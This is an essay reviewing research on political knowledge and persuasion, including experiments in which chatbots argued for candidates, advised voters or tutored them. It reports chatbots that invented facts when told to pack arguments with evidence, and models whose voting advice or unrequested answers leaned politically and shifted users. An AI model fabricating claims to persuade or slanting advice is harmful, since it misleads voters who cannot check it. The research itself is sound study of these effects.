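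The experiment addressed an old argument about whether uninformed voters can vote as if they were informed by following endorsements from groups they trust. Some scholars think they can, while others object that an endorsement is useless to people who don't know what the group stands for. The researchers thought an endorsement might help these people if it came with that information.

Contrary to the group's hopes, Republicans treated its endorsement of the Democrat as a reason to vote against the candidate. The endorsement helped some Republicans make up for their lack of political awareness. Kalla and Broockman list estimates of −22 points for phone calls and −30 points for visits in this experiment. Both are very imprecise, with intervals that just reach or cross zero, so the direction is more reliable than the size.

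This result complicates the idea that less informed people are simply easier to win over. They moved away from the group that was trying to persuade them, because it had told them enough to recognise it as an opponent. The result also fits Zaller's account of resistance, because some of them resisted once the canvassers had shown them the conflict with their loyalties.

Surveys during real campaigns allow a broader comparison between more and less aware people, though without random assignment. The 2004 National Annenberg Election Survey interviewed a panel of Americans before and after the presidential election, and its interviewers rated how well informed each person seemed. Attitudes shifted most among the least aware. The campaign also made some existing attitudes matter more in the choice between the candidates, an effect called priming. But on issues such as gay marriage and the Iraq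 war, priming was weak or absent among the least aware and grew with awareness.

In Druckman's formula for an attitude, persuasion changes the evaluations (v) and priming changes the weights (w). Either can change a vote. A campaign could therefore change the opinions of less aware people more, but influence the votes of more aware people just as much by changing how much each issue counts in their choice. An experiment that only measures agreement with a policy would miss the effect of priming.

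The survey has no comparison group that was not exposed to the campaign, so other events between the interviews could explain some of the changes. Some partisans may also have adopted their leaders' positions, as Lenz found, which would not win the candidates any votes.

### Simulating a fully informed public

Other researchers have estimated how people's preferences would differ if they knew more about politics. If shortcuts worked well enough, uninformed people would already vote as they would with full information, and there would be nothing to find. Ahlstrom-Vij (2023), in *Political Knowledge*, describes how researchers test this by simulation:

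1. They take a large survey that contains a knowledge quiz, questions about political preferences, and personal details such as age, income and education.
2. They fit a statistical model that predicts each person's chance of holding a preference from their quiz score and personal details. Many models let knowledge matter more for some groups than for others.
3. They raise every quiz score to the maximum, leave all the other details as they were, and calculate each person's chance again.
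4. They compare the average of the new chances with the preferences in the original survey.

In symbols, if p(k) is a person's predicted chance of supporting something at knowledge level k, then:

**Information effect = average of [p(maximum score) − p(actual score)]**

Here is an invented example, with 1,000 residents who say whether they support a tram line.

| Group | Residents | Support in the survey | Support in the simulation |
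|---|---|---|---|
| Renters, low score | 400 | 40% | 70% |
| Renters, high score | 100 | 70% | 70% |
| Owners, low score | 250 | 40% | 50% |
| Owners, high score | 250 | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 45.5% | 60% |

The simulation gives each low-scoring renter the opinion pattern of high-scoring renters, and does the same for owners. Support rises from 45.5% to 60%, so the information effect is 14.5 points.

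Real effects are usually smaller. Ahlstrom-Vij reports that Larry Bartels found in a 1996 study of American presidential elections that incumbents did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better. In a 2003 book on policy opinions, Scott Althaus found an average difference of 6.5 points between actual opinion and the simulated opinion of a fully informed public. The simulated public was less conservative on the environment and equal rights, for instance, but more conservative about the proper limits of government.

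Similar simulations of six Canadian elections found an average effect of 2.3 points and a different likely outcome in one. In six Swedish elections, full information would have given parties on the right an average net gain of 2.7 points and probably changed two outcomes. Ahlstrom-Vij's own example uses four true-or-false questions from a 2019 British survey of 30,842 people. If everyone had answered all four correctly, the share supporting "Remain" in the 2016 referendum on EU membership would have changed by 4.3 points.

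The method's main weakness is that informed people differ from uninformed people in more than information. Suppose most high-scoring renters in the tram example are cyclists who wanted fewer cars in town long before they read any local news. Their support would be 70% whatever they knew. The simulation would still attribute the 30-point gap between them and other renters to knowledge. It would predict that low-scoring renters would close the gap if they knew more, even though learning more might not change their support at all.

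Researchers reduce this problem by controlling for personal characteristics, which in the British example are gender, age, income, ethnicity and education. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that these controls also preserve much of what people know from their own lives, such as what it is like to be poor or to suffer racism, because those experiences tend to be associated with the same characteristics. But the controls don't include interest in politics or strength of party loyalty, which could affect both what people learn and what they prefer.

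A good defence of knowledge quizzes raises a second difficulty. The political scientist Arthur Lupia objects that voters don't need to know facts such as the chief justice's name. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that the questions are diagnostic, like a medical sign that reveals a disease without causing it. People who follow politics usually know such facts, while others usually don't.

If that is right, however, teaching everyone the answers would not produce an informed public, because the scores only indicate how informed people already are. The simulated voters with perfect scores are modeled on people who have followed politics for years. No conversation with a canvasser or a chatbot could give someone that history, so the 4.3 points in the British example don't predict what any single message would do.

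The size of an information effect can also understate how many people would change their minds, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. If more knowledge would move 20% of voters to the left and 18% to the right, the overall effect is only two points. The simulation also estimates movement towards the views of informed people, while a persuasive message can push people in any direction. Information effects suggest that many uninformed people's preferences would change if they learned more, but they don't show how easily someone else could change those preferences.

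### General knowledge and knowledge of the subject

Neither body of research establishes which missing facts matter. The relevant gap in voters' knowledge can be narrow, as in an experiment from the 2008 Senate election in Oregon that Kalla and Broockman describe. Todd Rogers and David Nickerson worked with an organisation that supported abortion rights, which first surveyed voters to find those who agreed with it. Many of these voters didn't realise that the Republican senator seeking re-election did not consistently share their view.

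The organisation then sent some of these voters letters about his position. The letters corrected their beliefs and reduced support for him by about 3.9 points (interval 1.2 to 6.6). Researchers have found few other clear effects close to a general election.

These voters had a firm opinion on abortion and were wrong about one politician's record, but they were not selected for low scores on a general political knowledge quiz. Someone with a perfect score could easily have made the same mistake, so Gilens's observation about policy facts also applies to facts about candidates.

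But telling voters a fact they didn't know was not enough by itself. The letters went only to people who cared about abortion rights and would dislike what they learned. The organisation left out people on the other side of the issue because the letters might have made them more favourable to the senator. Kalla and Broockman also note that few senators are so far out of step with their state, and that most voters don't answer the kind of survey used to identify the right audience. They acknowledge that the result could be a fluke.

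General political knowledge could make people more or less likely to use a new fact they learn. It might help them see why the fact matters, which is roughly what the canvassers in Pennsylvania had to explain to less aware Republicans. It might also help them argue the fact away, as Taber and Lodge believe. The philosopher Michael Hannon suggests that knowledge may do neither, because strong partisanship leads people both to learn about politics and to defend their side. In that case, well-informed people would resist unwelcome facts, but teaching someone about politics wouldn't make them more resistant.

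Ahlstrom-Vij adds that some stubbornness may be useful. When much political information is false or misleading, a person who is slow to accept new claims will reject many bad ones, though they will also reject some good ones.

The Oregon letters avoided most of this problem because they gave people a fact that served a view they already held. It is therefore still unclear how much general knowledge matters when people would rather not believe a fact. To measure this, researchers would need to test participants' general knowledge and whether they already knew a particular unwelcome fact, then give that fact to a random half of them.

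### What to expect from chatbots

If opinion change depends mostly on whether people lack knowledge of the subject, a general political knowledge quiz should predict it well on some topics and badly on others. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot tells people a damaging fact about a candidate, which changes the votes of one in ten people who didn't know the fact and of nobody who did.

| Contest | Low scorers who lack the fact | High scorers who lack it | Low scorers who change | High scorers who change |
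|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local judge | 95% | 85% | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| President | 30% | 5% | 3% | 0.5% |

In the presidential race, low scorers are six times as likely as high scorers to change their vote. In the judge's race, the two groups hardly differ because almost nobody knew the fact. High scorers in the judge's race change their vote nearly three times as often as low scorers in the presidential race. Knowledge would therefore seem to protect people from chatbots in a study of only the presidential race, but to make almost no difference in a study of only the judge's race.

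The field experiments make this pattern likely but don't prove it. Effects tended to be larger early in a campaign and for ballot measures and less prominent offices, and the Oregon letters worked by correcting one specific belief. But none of these studies compared the two kinds of knowledge in the same voters. Party labels, timing and the choice of audience could explain part of the pattern.

Low general knowledge should still predict some of the movement, since people who know little about politics are more likely to lack the particular fact too. They may also need more help to see why it matters, which a chatbot can explain in the same conversation, as the Pennsylvania canvassers did. They could then accept the argument more readily or reject it more firmly, depending on what they learn about their own interests and loyalties.

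An experiment's timing also affects its results. Kalla and Broockman note that survey experiments usually take place far from an election and measure opinions immediately, the same conditions under which campaign contact appeared to work. If a chatbot shifts opinions of an unfamiliar candidate in the spring, little of that effect may remain in November, when voters have heard from both sides and know the candidate's party. In a contest with hardly any coverage, voters would hear fewer competing messages before casting their ballots, whether or not they follow politics closely.

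## Experiments with chatbots that argue for one side

Almost everyone in a chatbot experiment talks with the chatbot, so these experiments measure how susceptible people are to its arguments, not how likely they are to encounter them in ordinary life. The best-known claim about chatbots and less informed voters comes from experiments that measured many personal traits but apparently not factual knowledge of politics.

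### Three elections and a ballot measure

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots during the 2024 American presidential campaign, a Massachusetts vote on legalising psychedelic drugs, and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland.

In the presidential experiment, 2,306 Americans first rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). The researchers randomly assigned them to name either the policy issue or the personal quality, such as integrity or competence, that mattered most to them in a candidate. Participants wrote about why it mattered and how the candidates differed on it. Each then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for either Harris or Trump. The chatbot had the participant's written answers and could search the internet.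 Afterwards, participants rated their preference again.

The candidate experiments compared two groups of people whose chatbots argued for opposite sides. Nobody had a neutral conversation, so the table shows how far apart the two groups ended up on a 100-point scale.

| Contest | People compared | Gap between opposed chatbots | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
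| Canadian federal election | 766 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Polish president | 523 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |
| Massachusetts ballot measure, people without extreme views | 193 | 22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 |

The Canadian and Polish figures are for participants who talked with chatbots given the standard instructions. Other participants in those countries talked with chatbots that had to avoid certain methods of persuasion.

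Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides, so one chatbot's effect is roughly half as large. In Canada, people moved an average of 4.6 points towards Mark Carney after talking with the chatbot that supported him, and 5.2 points towards Pierre Poilievre after talking with the other one.

The chatbots also changed how people said they would vote. Asked how they would vote if the election were held that day, Americans who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than those who had talked with the pro-Trump one. The equivalent gap for Carney was 8.4 points. About a third of the American shift in preference remained at a follow-up an average of 41 days later.

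The Massachusetts experiment also included people with extreme views. Among 99 strong opponents of legalisation, who had rated their support below 20, those who heard the case for it ended up 14.8 points more favourable than those who talked with a control chatbot. Among 209 strong supporters, arguments against it lowered support by 5.6 points. The strong opponents moved at least as far as people in the middle, whose shift was about 11 points if it is taken as half of the 22.7-point gap. The estimate for opponents is imprecise (6.0 to 23.7), but it illustrates the Bayesian distinction between a person's position and their certainty, since someone can reject psychedelic drugs outright without having thought much about them.

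The American participants were told beforehand that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, although according to a Nature Asia press release (2025), participants knew it would try to persuade them. Either way, almost anyone can tell that an argument for Harris is an argument against Trump. The presidential contest is therefore a poor test of Zaller's idea that less informed people accept some arguments because they don't see the conflict with their own loyalties.

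### The origin of the claim about less informed people

Scientific American reported that less informed people were the most persuadable. This is the reporter's own wording, though it directly follows a quotation from David Rand. The claim most likely comes from an analysis that the researchers added during peer review.

The journal published the referees' comments and the researchers' replies under the paper's earlier title, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. One referee asked whether some groups were more susceptible than others. The researchers replied that effects were consistently smaller across the experiments among people who were more politically involved, and larger among people who trusted AI more. The effects were still statistically significant among highly involved people and among those with little trust in AI. Effects also seemed smaller among older participants,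 but the researchers found no evidence that they varied by education, gender or race.

If this reply is the source, "less informed" is a loose paraphrase of "less involved". In the American experiment, participants rated their own political involvement from 0 to 100. More involved people probably know more about politics on average, but they also tend to have stronger party loyalties and firmer opinions, either of which could make them harder to persuade. Education usually goes with political knowledge, so the lack of a difference by education is another reason for caution.

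The analysis behind the reply used causal forests, a statistical method that searches for groups in which a treatment has different effects. It works roughly as follows, using the hypothetical tram experiment as an example:

1. A program looks for the trait that best separates people with large treatment effects from people with small ones. It might divide participants at age 50 because the tram chat raises support by 10 points among younger people and by 5 among older people.
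2. It divides each of these groups again, perhaps by trust in AI among the younger people and by income among the older ones, until the groups become small. The result is called a tree.
3. It grows many such trees, each from a different random part of the data.
4. It combines the trees to estimate the treatment effect for someone with any given set of traits.

With this method, researchers don't have to guess which traits matter, but a search through many traits will find some differences that are due to chance. Lin and colleagues reduced this problem by estimating the effects on participants whose data they hadn't used to grow the trees.

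The Canadian forest used 19 traits and the Polish forest used 18. Both lists include education, political interest and political involvement, but neither includes a quiz on political facts. A forest also ranks traits by how often its trees split people on them, weighted by how early the split comes. Trust in AI ranked first in Canada, and age ranked first in Poland.

These rankings are a poor guide to the size of a difference. They also divide importance between overlapping traits. Most people who are interested in politics are also involved in it, so some trees will use interest and others involvement, and each trait may look less important than the two together.

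To show the effect of a single trait, the researchers varied it and held the others at their median values. An estimate for involvement therefore compares people with the same interest in politics, education and likelihood of voting. Those traits are much of what usually distinguishes politically engaged citizens from disengaged ones, so the full difference between the two groups could be larger or smaller than the estimate.

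A referee later objected that the paper discussed the forests as if they confirmed a prediction. The researchers replied that the forest analysis wasn't central to the paper's claims, and agreed to label it exploratory because they hadn't planned it before collecting the data.

People less involved in politics probably moved somewhat further in these experiments, but other results give no sign of a strong pattern. In the American follow-up survey, people who had paid close attention to election news kept about as much of their change in candidate preference as people who had not. In Canada, regular users of tools like ChatGPT seemed to move a little further than other people, though the difference was not statistically significant, and there was no sign of this in Poland.

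Vargiu and Nai (2025), who refereed the paper, summarised its findings for Nature in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. They report that chatbots had larger effects on people who initially opposed the candidate and in conversations about policy, but they don't mention a difference by political knowledge.

### People who were not certain to vote

Less engaged people could also affect an election by voting when they would otherwise have stayed at home. Besides trying to win support, the American chatbots were meant to encourage voting among people who already preferred their candidate and discourage it among everyone else.

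Before and after the conversation, participants rated how likely they were to vote, from 0 to 100. The next table shows how much higher this rating was among people who talked with their own side's chatbot than among people who talked with the opposing one.

| Initial preference | Already certain to vote | Not certain to vote |
|---|---|---|
| Harris | 0.5 (0.1 to 1.0) | 5.2 (2.3 to 8.0) |
| Trump | 0.8 (0.1 to 1.5) | 4.0 (1.2 to 6.9) |

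People who had already given the maximum rating could not raise it, which accounts for at least part of the difference between the columns. The gaps seem to come from encouragement, since ratings rose by more than two points on average after a conversation with a friendly chatbot, while the opposing chatbot's attempts to discourage people had no detectable effect.

The results from the other two countries are weaker. In Canada, neither candidate's supporters became significantly more likely to vote after talking with their own side's chatbot than after talking with the opposing one. Those who began below the median raised their ratings by more than five points after talking with their own side's chatbot, but some of that rise could have happened without the conversation. In Poland, Rafał Trzaskowski's supporters gave ratings 4.4 points higher after talking with their own side's chatbot than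 after talking with the opposing one, but there was no clear effect on Karol Nawrocki's supporters.

Delli Carpini and Keeter found that people who score higher on political quizzes tend to participate more, so many people who are unsure about voting probably know less about politics than regular voters. By persuading them to vote, chatbots could increase the electoral weight of low-information citizens without changing their opinions. This would raise the turnout term in the formula for a vote shift.

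However, a rating of 85 instead of 80 is only a stated intention. The researchers told participants the experiment's purpose before election day to avoid influencing real votes, so they couldn't measure whether anyone's behaviour changed. The large advertising experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues did measure turnout among less informed voters and found no average effect.

### Facts as the means of persuasion

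Which people chatbots sway most should also depend on how the chatbots persuade. To test how they persuade, Lin and colleagues told some of the Canadian and Polish chatbots not to use facts or evidence. These chatbots used stories and comparisons instead. One likened Carney to a ship's captain in rough water and then to a skilled gardener. The gap between chatbots arguing for opposing sides fell from 10.0 to about 4.2 points in Canada, and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland.

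The instruction also barred the chatbots from using counterevidence and other appeals to reason, so the comparison tests rational argument as a whole more than facts alone. The chatbots lost most of their persuasive effect when they could not use rational argument.

Hackenburg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a set of British experiments published in Science in 2025. They collected 76,977 responses on 707 political issues and compared 19 of the language models that chatbots run on. According to Vargiu and Nai, a tenfold increase in a model's computing power raised its effect by about 1.6 percentage points, while extra training in persuasion made models up to 50% more effective. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed.

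Rand, who worked on both sets of experiments, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that the most effective approach combined this kind of training with an instruction to pack arguments with as many facts as possible. But more persuasive models also made more inaccurate claims. In Scientific American, he explains that a chatbot told to keep producing facts eventually runs out of accurate ones and starts inventing others.

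If chatbots persuade mainly by supplying facts, people who already know those facts should change their views less. But with 707 issues, a general quiz would often fail to identify those people, or those who could spot an invented statistic, such as one about hospital waiting times.

The difference between 16 and 26 points also shows how comparing people by political knowledge could mislead. Suppose a chatbot moves people who initially disagree with it by 26 points and everyone else by 6, regardless of how much they know about politics. If 60% of less informed people and 40% of well-informed people initially disagree, the less informed will move by 18 points on average and the well-informed by 14. Less informed people would then seem more persuadable, even though knowledge made no difference to anyone's response.

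Lin and colleagues argue that their results contradict theories of motivated reasoning, since facts persuaded even people who opposed the candidate. This is good evidence against the claim that partisans ignore unwelcome facts, but weaker evidence against Taber and Lodge's argument that knowledge helps people argue against such facts. To test that argument, the researchers would have had to compare how far each candidate's more and less politically knowledgeable opponents moved. Opponents also had more room to move than supporters, many of whom had already given their candidate the highest possible rating.

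### Enjoying thought and claiming expertise

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest contrary evidence in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They measured participants' need for cognition and asked them to rate their own expertise.

In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a chatbot, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. The adviser was right about all of the first four questions for some participants and wrong about all four for others. The fifth question measured how much participants still relied on the adviser.

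When participants didn't learn the correct answers, the chatbot's record made almost no difference to whether they accepted its answer. On the fifth question, 90% accepted the answer of a chatbot that had been right four times, and 89% accepted that of one that had been wrong four times. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 95% and 61%. Jones and colleagues point out that political questions may never be decisively settled, so voters would rarely get this kind of feedback.

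Resistance to persuasion was 3.9 points higher for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition, as measured by a questionnaire. Expertise in physics, logic or probability did not predict resistance. If the same holds in politics, the habit of thinking arguments through, which some low-information citizens have and some well-informed ones lack, protects people better than knowledge does.

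However, the advisers in these experiments often defended false answers. The environmental policy experiment that Druckman describes suggests that careful thinkers may not resist good arguments in the same way.

The result on expertise may not apply directly to politics, because the questions, such as whether a canoe floats higher or lower, had correct answers and no bearing on anyone's party or values. In politics, knowledge may protect people partly because it helps them defend a side or recognise an opponent's argument, and neither use arises in a physics puzzle. A null result for expertise in physics therefore does not test the main theories about political knowledge.

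The measure of expertise is also weak. Participants rated their own expertise after the conversations, when a chatbot might already have lowered their confidence. The researchers chose difficult questions, which students in an earlier test answered correctly only 47% of the time, so self-described experts may not have known the answers either. Participants in the first three experiments were psychology students, who probably differ less in knowledge than the public does.

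Comparing the second and third experiments gives a better indication of the effect of knowledge. In the second, the fifth question was one participants had been unsure about, with an average confidence of 23%. In the third, it was one they had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. Among people who didn't learn the correct answers along the way, the chatbot succeeded about 89% of the time in the second experiment but only 38% to 48% in the third.

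Firm, correct beliefs about the question itself thus seem to have protected people considerably, though far from completely. The comparison can't separate the effect of knowledge from that of confidence. It also involves different participants, and many in the second experiment had started with the wrong answer.

Other results in the first two experiments suggest that such beliefs help people tell good arguments from bad ones. Participants' first conversations were about questions they had answered with high confidence. When the chatbot disagreed with them, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was right and 57% of the time if it was wrong. On the fifth question, which they were unsure about, it was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong.

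### Differences between people and between topics

How far opinions move also depends heavily on the contest. The gap in Canada was more than three times as large as in the American presidential election, and the gap in Massachusetts among people without extreme views was almost eight times as large.

Differences between people within the American sample would have to be extreme to match this. If neither half of the participants moved away from its chatbot's position, the gap for the less involved half could be at most 5.8 points, and only if the more involved half didn't move at all. That is still well below the Canadian average of 10.0.

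Lin and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the small American effect. Participants had probably already heard a great deal about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. A contest between two parties may also leave less room for persuasion than one between several. And the American chatbots gave a mixed message to people who opposed their candidate, trying both to win them over and to discourage them from voting. The first explanation fits the canvassing studies, in which persuasion was harder in contests between famous candidates, but the experiments can't show which of the three is right.

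The American experiment includes one comparison in which the topic of conversation was randomly assigned. The regression results imply a gap of about 3.8 points when people discussed a policy and 1.9 when they discussed a candidate's personal qualities. The candidates, the period and the kind of participant were the same, so discussing policy instead of personal qualities roughly doubled the effect. Discussions of policy may give a chatbot more facts to use.

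Experiments on single policies show the same pattern. Chen and colleagues found that one chatbot shifted views on college tuition for undocumented immigrants by the equivalent of about 9 points out of 100, whereas each of the Canadian chatbots moved people by about 5 points. Even the smallest effect in Massachusetts, 5.6 points among strong supporters of legalisation, was about four times the effect of one chatbot in the American presidential contest.

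Jones and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, both led by Hackenburg, in which language models influenced political opinions as effectively as political consultants and expert debaters. If chatbots persuade about as well as skilled people, the canvassing studies are a reasonable guide to which contests chatbots can influence.

How far opinion moves overall depends mainly on the topic, but each group's share of that movement depends on differences between people. If the less involved half of an electorate moves twice as far as the other half, it accounts for two-thirds of the total shift, whether the average shift is one point or ten. The total would be very small in the American presidential race but could be much larger for a local ballot measure, even if the less involved half accounted for two-thirds of it in both.

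## Studies of chatbots that inform or advise voters

A chatbot can influence a vote even when nobody has told it to persuade. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who asked Claude how to vote strategically for mayor to stop a Republican candidate. Claude advised her to choose the incumbent, Karen Bass, over city council member Nithya Raman.

A chatbot's advice may help voters act on their own goals, or it may pass on the model's political leanings or mistakes. People who know little about politics have the most to learn from good advice, but they are also the least likely to notice when it is slanted or wrong.

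### Chatbots and search engines

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports the British trials on which the AI Security Institute based its finding that people learn about as much from chatbots as from search engines. In the first trial, 1,147 people rated how far they agreed with 16 statements, half true and half false, about four topics, including immigration and climate change. Each person then researched two of the topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated all the statements again. The researchers used the other two topics to measure how much ratings changed without research.

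Researching with a chatbot or search engine increased belief in true statements relative to false ones by 0.26 units on the scale of the statistical model. The difference between the two methods was 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. That interval extends beyond the range Luettgau and colleagues had defined as negligible, −0.05 to 0.05, so one method could still be noticeably better, although they interpret the result as equivalence.

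After researching a topic, people also agreed more with progressive views on it and less with conservative ones, by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or ordinary search. A change of opinion after talking with a chatbot therefore doesn't by itself show that the chatbot was biased.

Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports a similar finding about learning, from two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help. They learned about as much as Google users but understood the material better.

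Luettgau and colleagues didn't include prior knowledge in their models, so their results can't show whether the least informed people learned the most. If people learn about as much from chatbots as from search engines on average, chatbots will change the knowledge gap only by helping some groups more than others or by attracting people who would never have searched.

### Who learns more

*BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, tested a chatbot on 1,463 California voters before the state's November 2024 referendums. A random half used the chatbot, which drew its answers from the official voter guide, and the rest used the guide itself. Everyone took a paid quiz on one ballot measure, such as a higher minimum wage, and could consult their source while answering.

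Guide readers got 76% of in-depth questions right, meaning those whose answers lay deep in the guide, and chatbot users scored 13.7 percentage points higher. The two groups did equally well on basic questions. The chatbot also roughly halved how often people felt highly certain of a wrong answer to an in-depth question.

The researchers then asked what payment people would want for answering one more question, to gauge how much effort it seemed to take. Among people who said they hadn't known about the measure, guide readers asked for 47 cents on average and chatbot users for about 6 cents less. Among people who had known about the measure, the chatbot made no clear difference. The chatbot therefore narrowed the gap between these two groups in how much effort getting information seemed to take, but only in the half of the sample who had seen their quiz scores. Ash and colleagues suggest that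 people misjudge how useful the chatbot is until they see how well they did with it.

The gain in accuracy had disappeared a week later, when both groups took a quiz without their sources and got about 66% right. More than a third of the messages to the chatbot were pasted quiz questions, so many people probably looked up the answers without trying to remember them. Not remembering the facts may matter little to someone who fills in a postal ballot at home and can look them up again.

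The experiment found no detectable effect on turnout. The estimated effects on "yes" votes ranged from 1 to 9 percentage points across the three measures, but the standard errors were about 6 points, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect. About 80% of participants had attended college, so the sample included few of the people most likely to need help.

Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026), in *Learning Through Dialogue*, found a pattern that would widen the gap. They analysed 397 conversations between 152 people and a chatbot tutor about American or Indian politics. The tutor explained news articles and asked open questions, but didn't directly answer questions from the knowledge test that people took before and after.

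Longer conversations were associated with larger knowledge gains among people with high political efficacy, meaning that they felt able to understand and take part in politics. Conversation length made no clear difference among people with low efficacy. Longer conversations were also associated with larger gains among people who used more words such as "realise" and "understand", which the researchers treat as signs of reflection.

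Efficacy is different from knowledge. The researchers also didn't assign people to long or short conversations, so people who were learning a lot may have kept talking. Still, the difference from the California result is plausible, because a voter can paste a question into a chatbot without knowing much, but needs to think of good questions to have a long discussion.

A chatbot can also make people feel better informed than they are. In the tutoring study, when explanation made up more of the chatbot's messages, people gained more confidence but no more knowledge. *In Pursuit of Informed Voters* (Kamoen, Liebrecht and van Lieshout, 2026) reports a similar result for a chatbot added to a voting advice website. Users thought they knew more, but their factual knowledge was no higher. A follow-up with 144 people found the same pattern at different levels of political sophistication, although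 a sample that small could easily miss a difference between levels. Researchers wrote this chatbot's answers in advance, so a language model might teach people more.

*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a German voting advice chatbot. People with moderately high political interest had about twice the odds of reporting a larger knowledge gain as the most interested people. People with moderately low confidence in their political abilities also reported larger gains than the most confident. The largest reported gains were near the middle of the range for both interest and confidence. Self-reports are weak evidence of who learns most, however, because they may partly reflect who is inclined to say they have learned something.

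Jaidka and Furniturewala conclude in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* that searching with a chatbot can also widen gender gaps in political knowledge.

Even large gains in knowledge may not change votes. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments by the political scientist Semra Sevi and colleagues. The participants were nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 who supported no party. A neutral chatbot told them where the parties stood on issues they cared about. Their knowledge of party positions rose by about 13 percentage points on those issues and about 4 on others, but their party preferences and voting intentions hardly changed. Sevi suggests that some of them may not have wanted to join either side in such a polarised country. The experiments didn't include committed partisans, so they can't show whether unaffiliated people learned more than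 others.

### Advice on which party to choose

Voting advice websites ask people's opinions on a list of policies and show which party agrees with them most. Their heaviest users are young, highly educated and very interested in politics. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) argue that general chatbots could give the same help to people who would never visit such a website.

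To test the quality of the advice, they took survey answers from 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash each person's positions on taxes and spending, immigration and climate change, along with how much each issue mattered to them, and asked which party the person should choose. This was a simulation, so none of the voters saw the advice. The researchers scored how well each party fitted a voter as follows:

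**Match = −Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − zᵢ|**

Here xᵢ is the voter's position on an issue (from 1 to 11), zᵢ is the party's position according to country experts, and wᵢ is the issue's importance to the voter (from 1 to 5). A perfect match scores 0, and worse matches have more negative scores.

In a hypothetical two-issue example, a voter's position is 8 on immigration, with an importance of 5, and 4 on climate, with an importance of 2.

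| Party | Immigration | Climate | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one the voter chose | 5 | 4 | −15 |
| The one Gemini recommends | 7 | 6 | −9 |
| The best available | 8 | 6 | −4 |

Following the advice would improve this voter's match by 6, but the voter would still miss a further 5.

In the real data, Gemini's choice was a better match than the party they voted for in the case of just over half of the voters, and a worse match for about 12%. For most of the rest, Gemini chose the party they had voted for. The average improvement was 7.84, which is like moving about 1.5 points closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance. The predicted improvement was 43% larger for people with the lowest political interest than for those with the highest, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated.

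Less interested people gained more from Gemini's advice because their actual votes matched their stated views less well, which left more room for improvement. How far Gemini's choice fell short of the best available party didn't vary clearly with interest or education. If everyone followed the advice, the gap between more and less interested people in how well their votes match their views would narrow.

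But some of that gap may not be real. Delli Carpini and Keeter found that people with low quiz scores give less stable answers about several political topics. If someone gives a careless answer about immigration, their actual vote will look like a poor match, and Gemini's advice will look better because it relies on the same careless answer the researchers used to judge it. The match score also ignores everything outside the three issues, such as a party's competence or the voter's trust in its leader.

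One experiment suggests that real voters can benefit too. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, researchers tested an AI voter guide on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 campaign. Its users chose candidates closer to their own policy preferences than did people who relied on their usual sources, and reported a stronger intention to vote.

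But Gemini's recommendations also leaned in a consistent direction. It recommended the far-right party AfD to 29% of the German sample, compared with about 19% under a simple model based on the match formula and about 15% who had actually voted for the party. It recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to fewer than 2%, compared with 5% under the formula. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people for whom the formula chose another party on the right, so Gemini usually placed voters roughly correctly on the left-right spectrum but recommended the wrong party.

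Chatbots' political leanings vary. Before Japan's February 2026 election, researchers asked five models to advise fictional voters. The models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to those with left-leaning views, according to APARC, an Asia-Pacific research centre at Stanford University. The researchers attribute this to the information the models could find online. Eva Simon of the civil liberties group Liberties reports that during Hungary's 2026 campaign, ChatGPT and Gemini didn't give reliable advice on which party matched a voter's views.

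People who ask a chatbot for a recommendation because they don't know the parties have little basis for questioning its answer, though people who know the parties well may notice when it is odd.

### Leanings that nobody asked for

A model's leaning can also influence people who ask about a policy or a candidate without asking for a recommendation. Two early studies examined this during the 2024 American campaign. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), voters discussed Joe Biden and Donald Trump with language models that leaned left but had not been told to persuade them. Biden supporters and neutral voters tended to move towards Biden when the model's answers strongly favoured him. Trump supporters tended to move away from Trump when the answers favoured Biden only subtly.

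The result for Trump supporters fits Zaller's account of resistance, because people find it harder to recognise that a subtle leaning conflicts with their loyalties. But the result is a correlation between what the model wrote and how people changed, and what people wrote could have affected both. It also combines more and less informed supporters, whom a proper test of the theory would need to compare.

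In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans made political decisions with a chatbot that was liberal, conservative or neutral, without knowing which. Noticing the bias didn't reduce its effect. People who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected.

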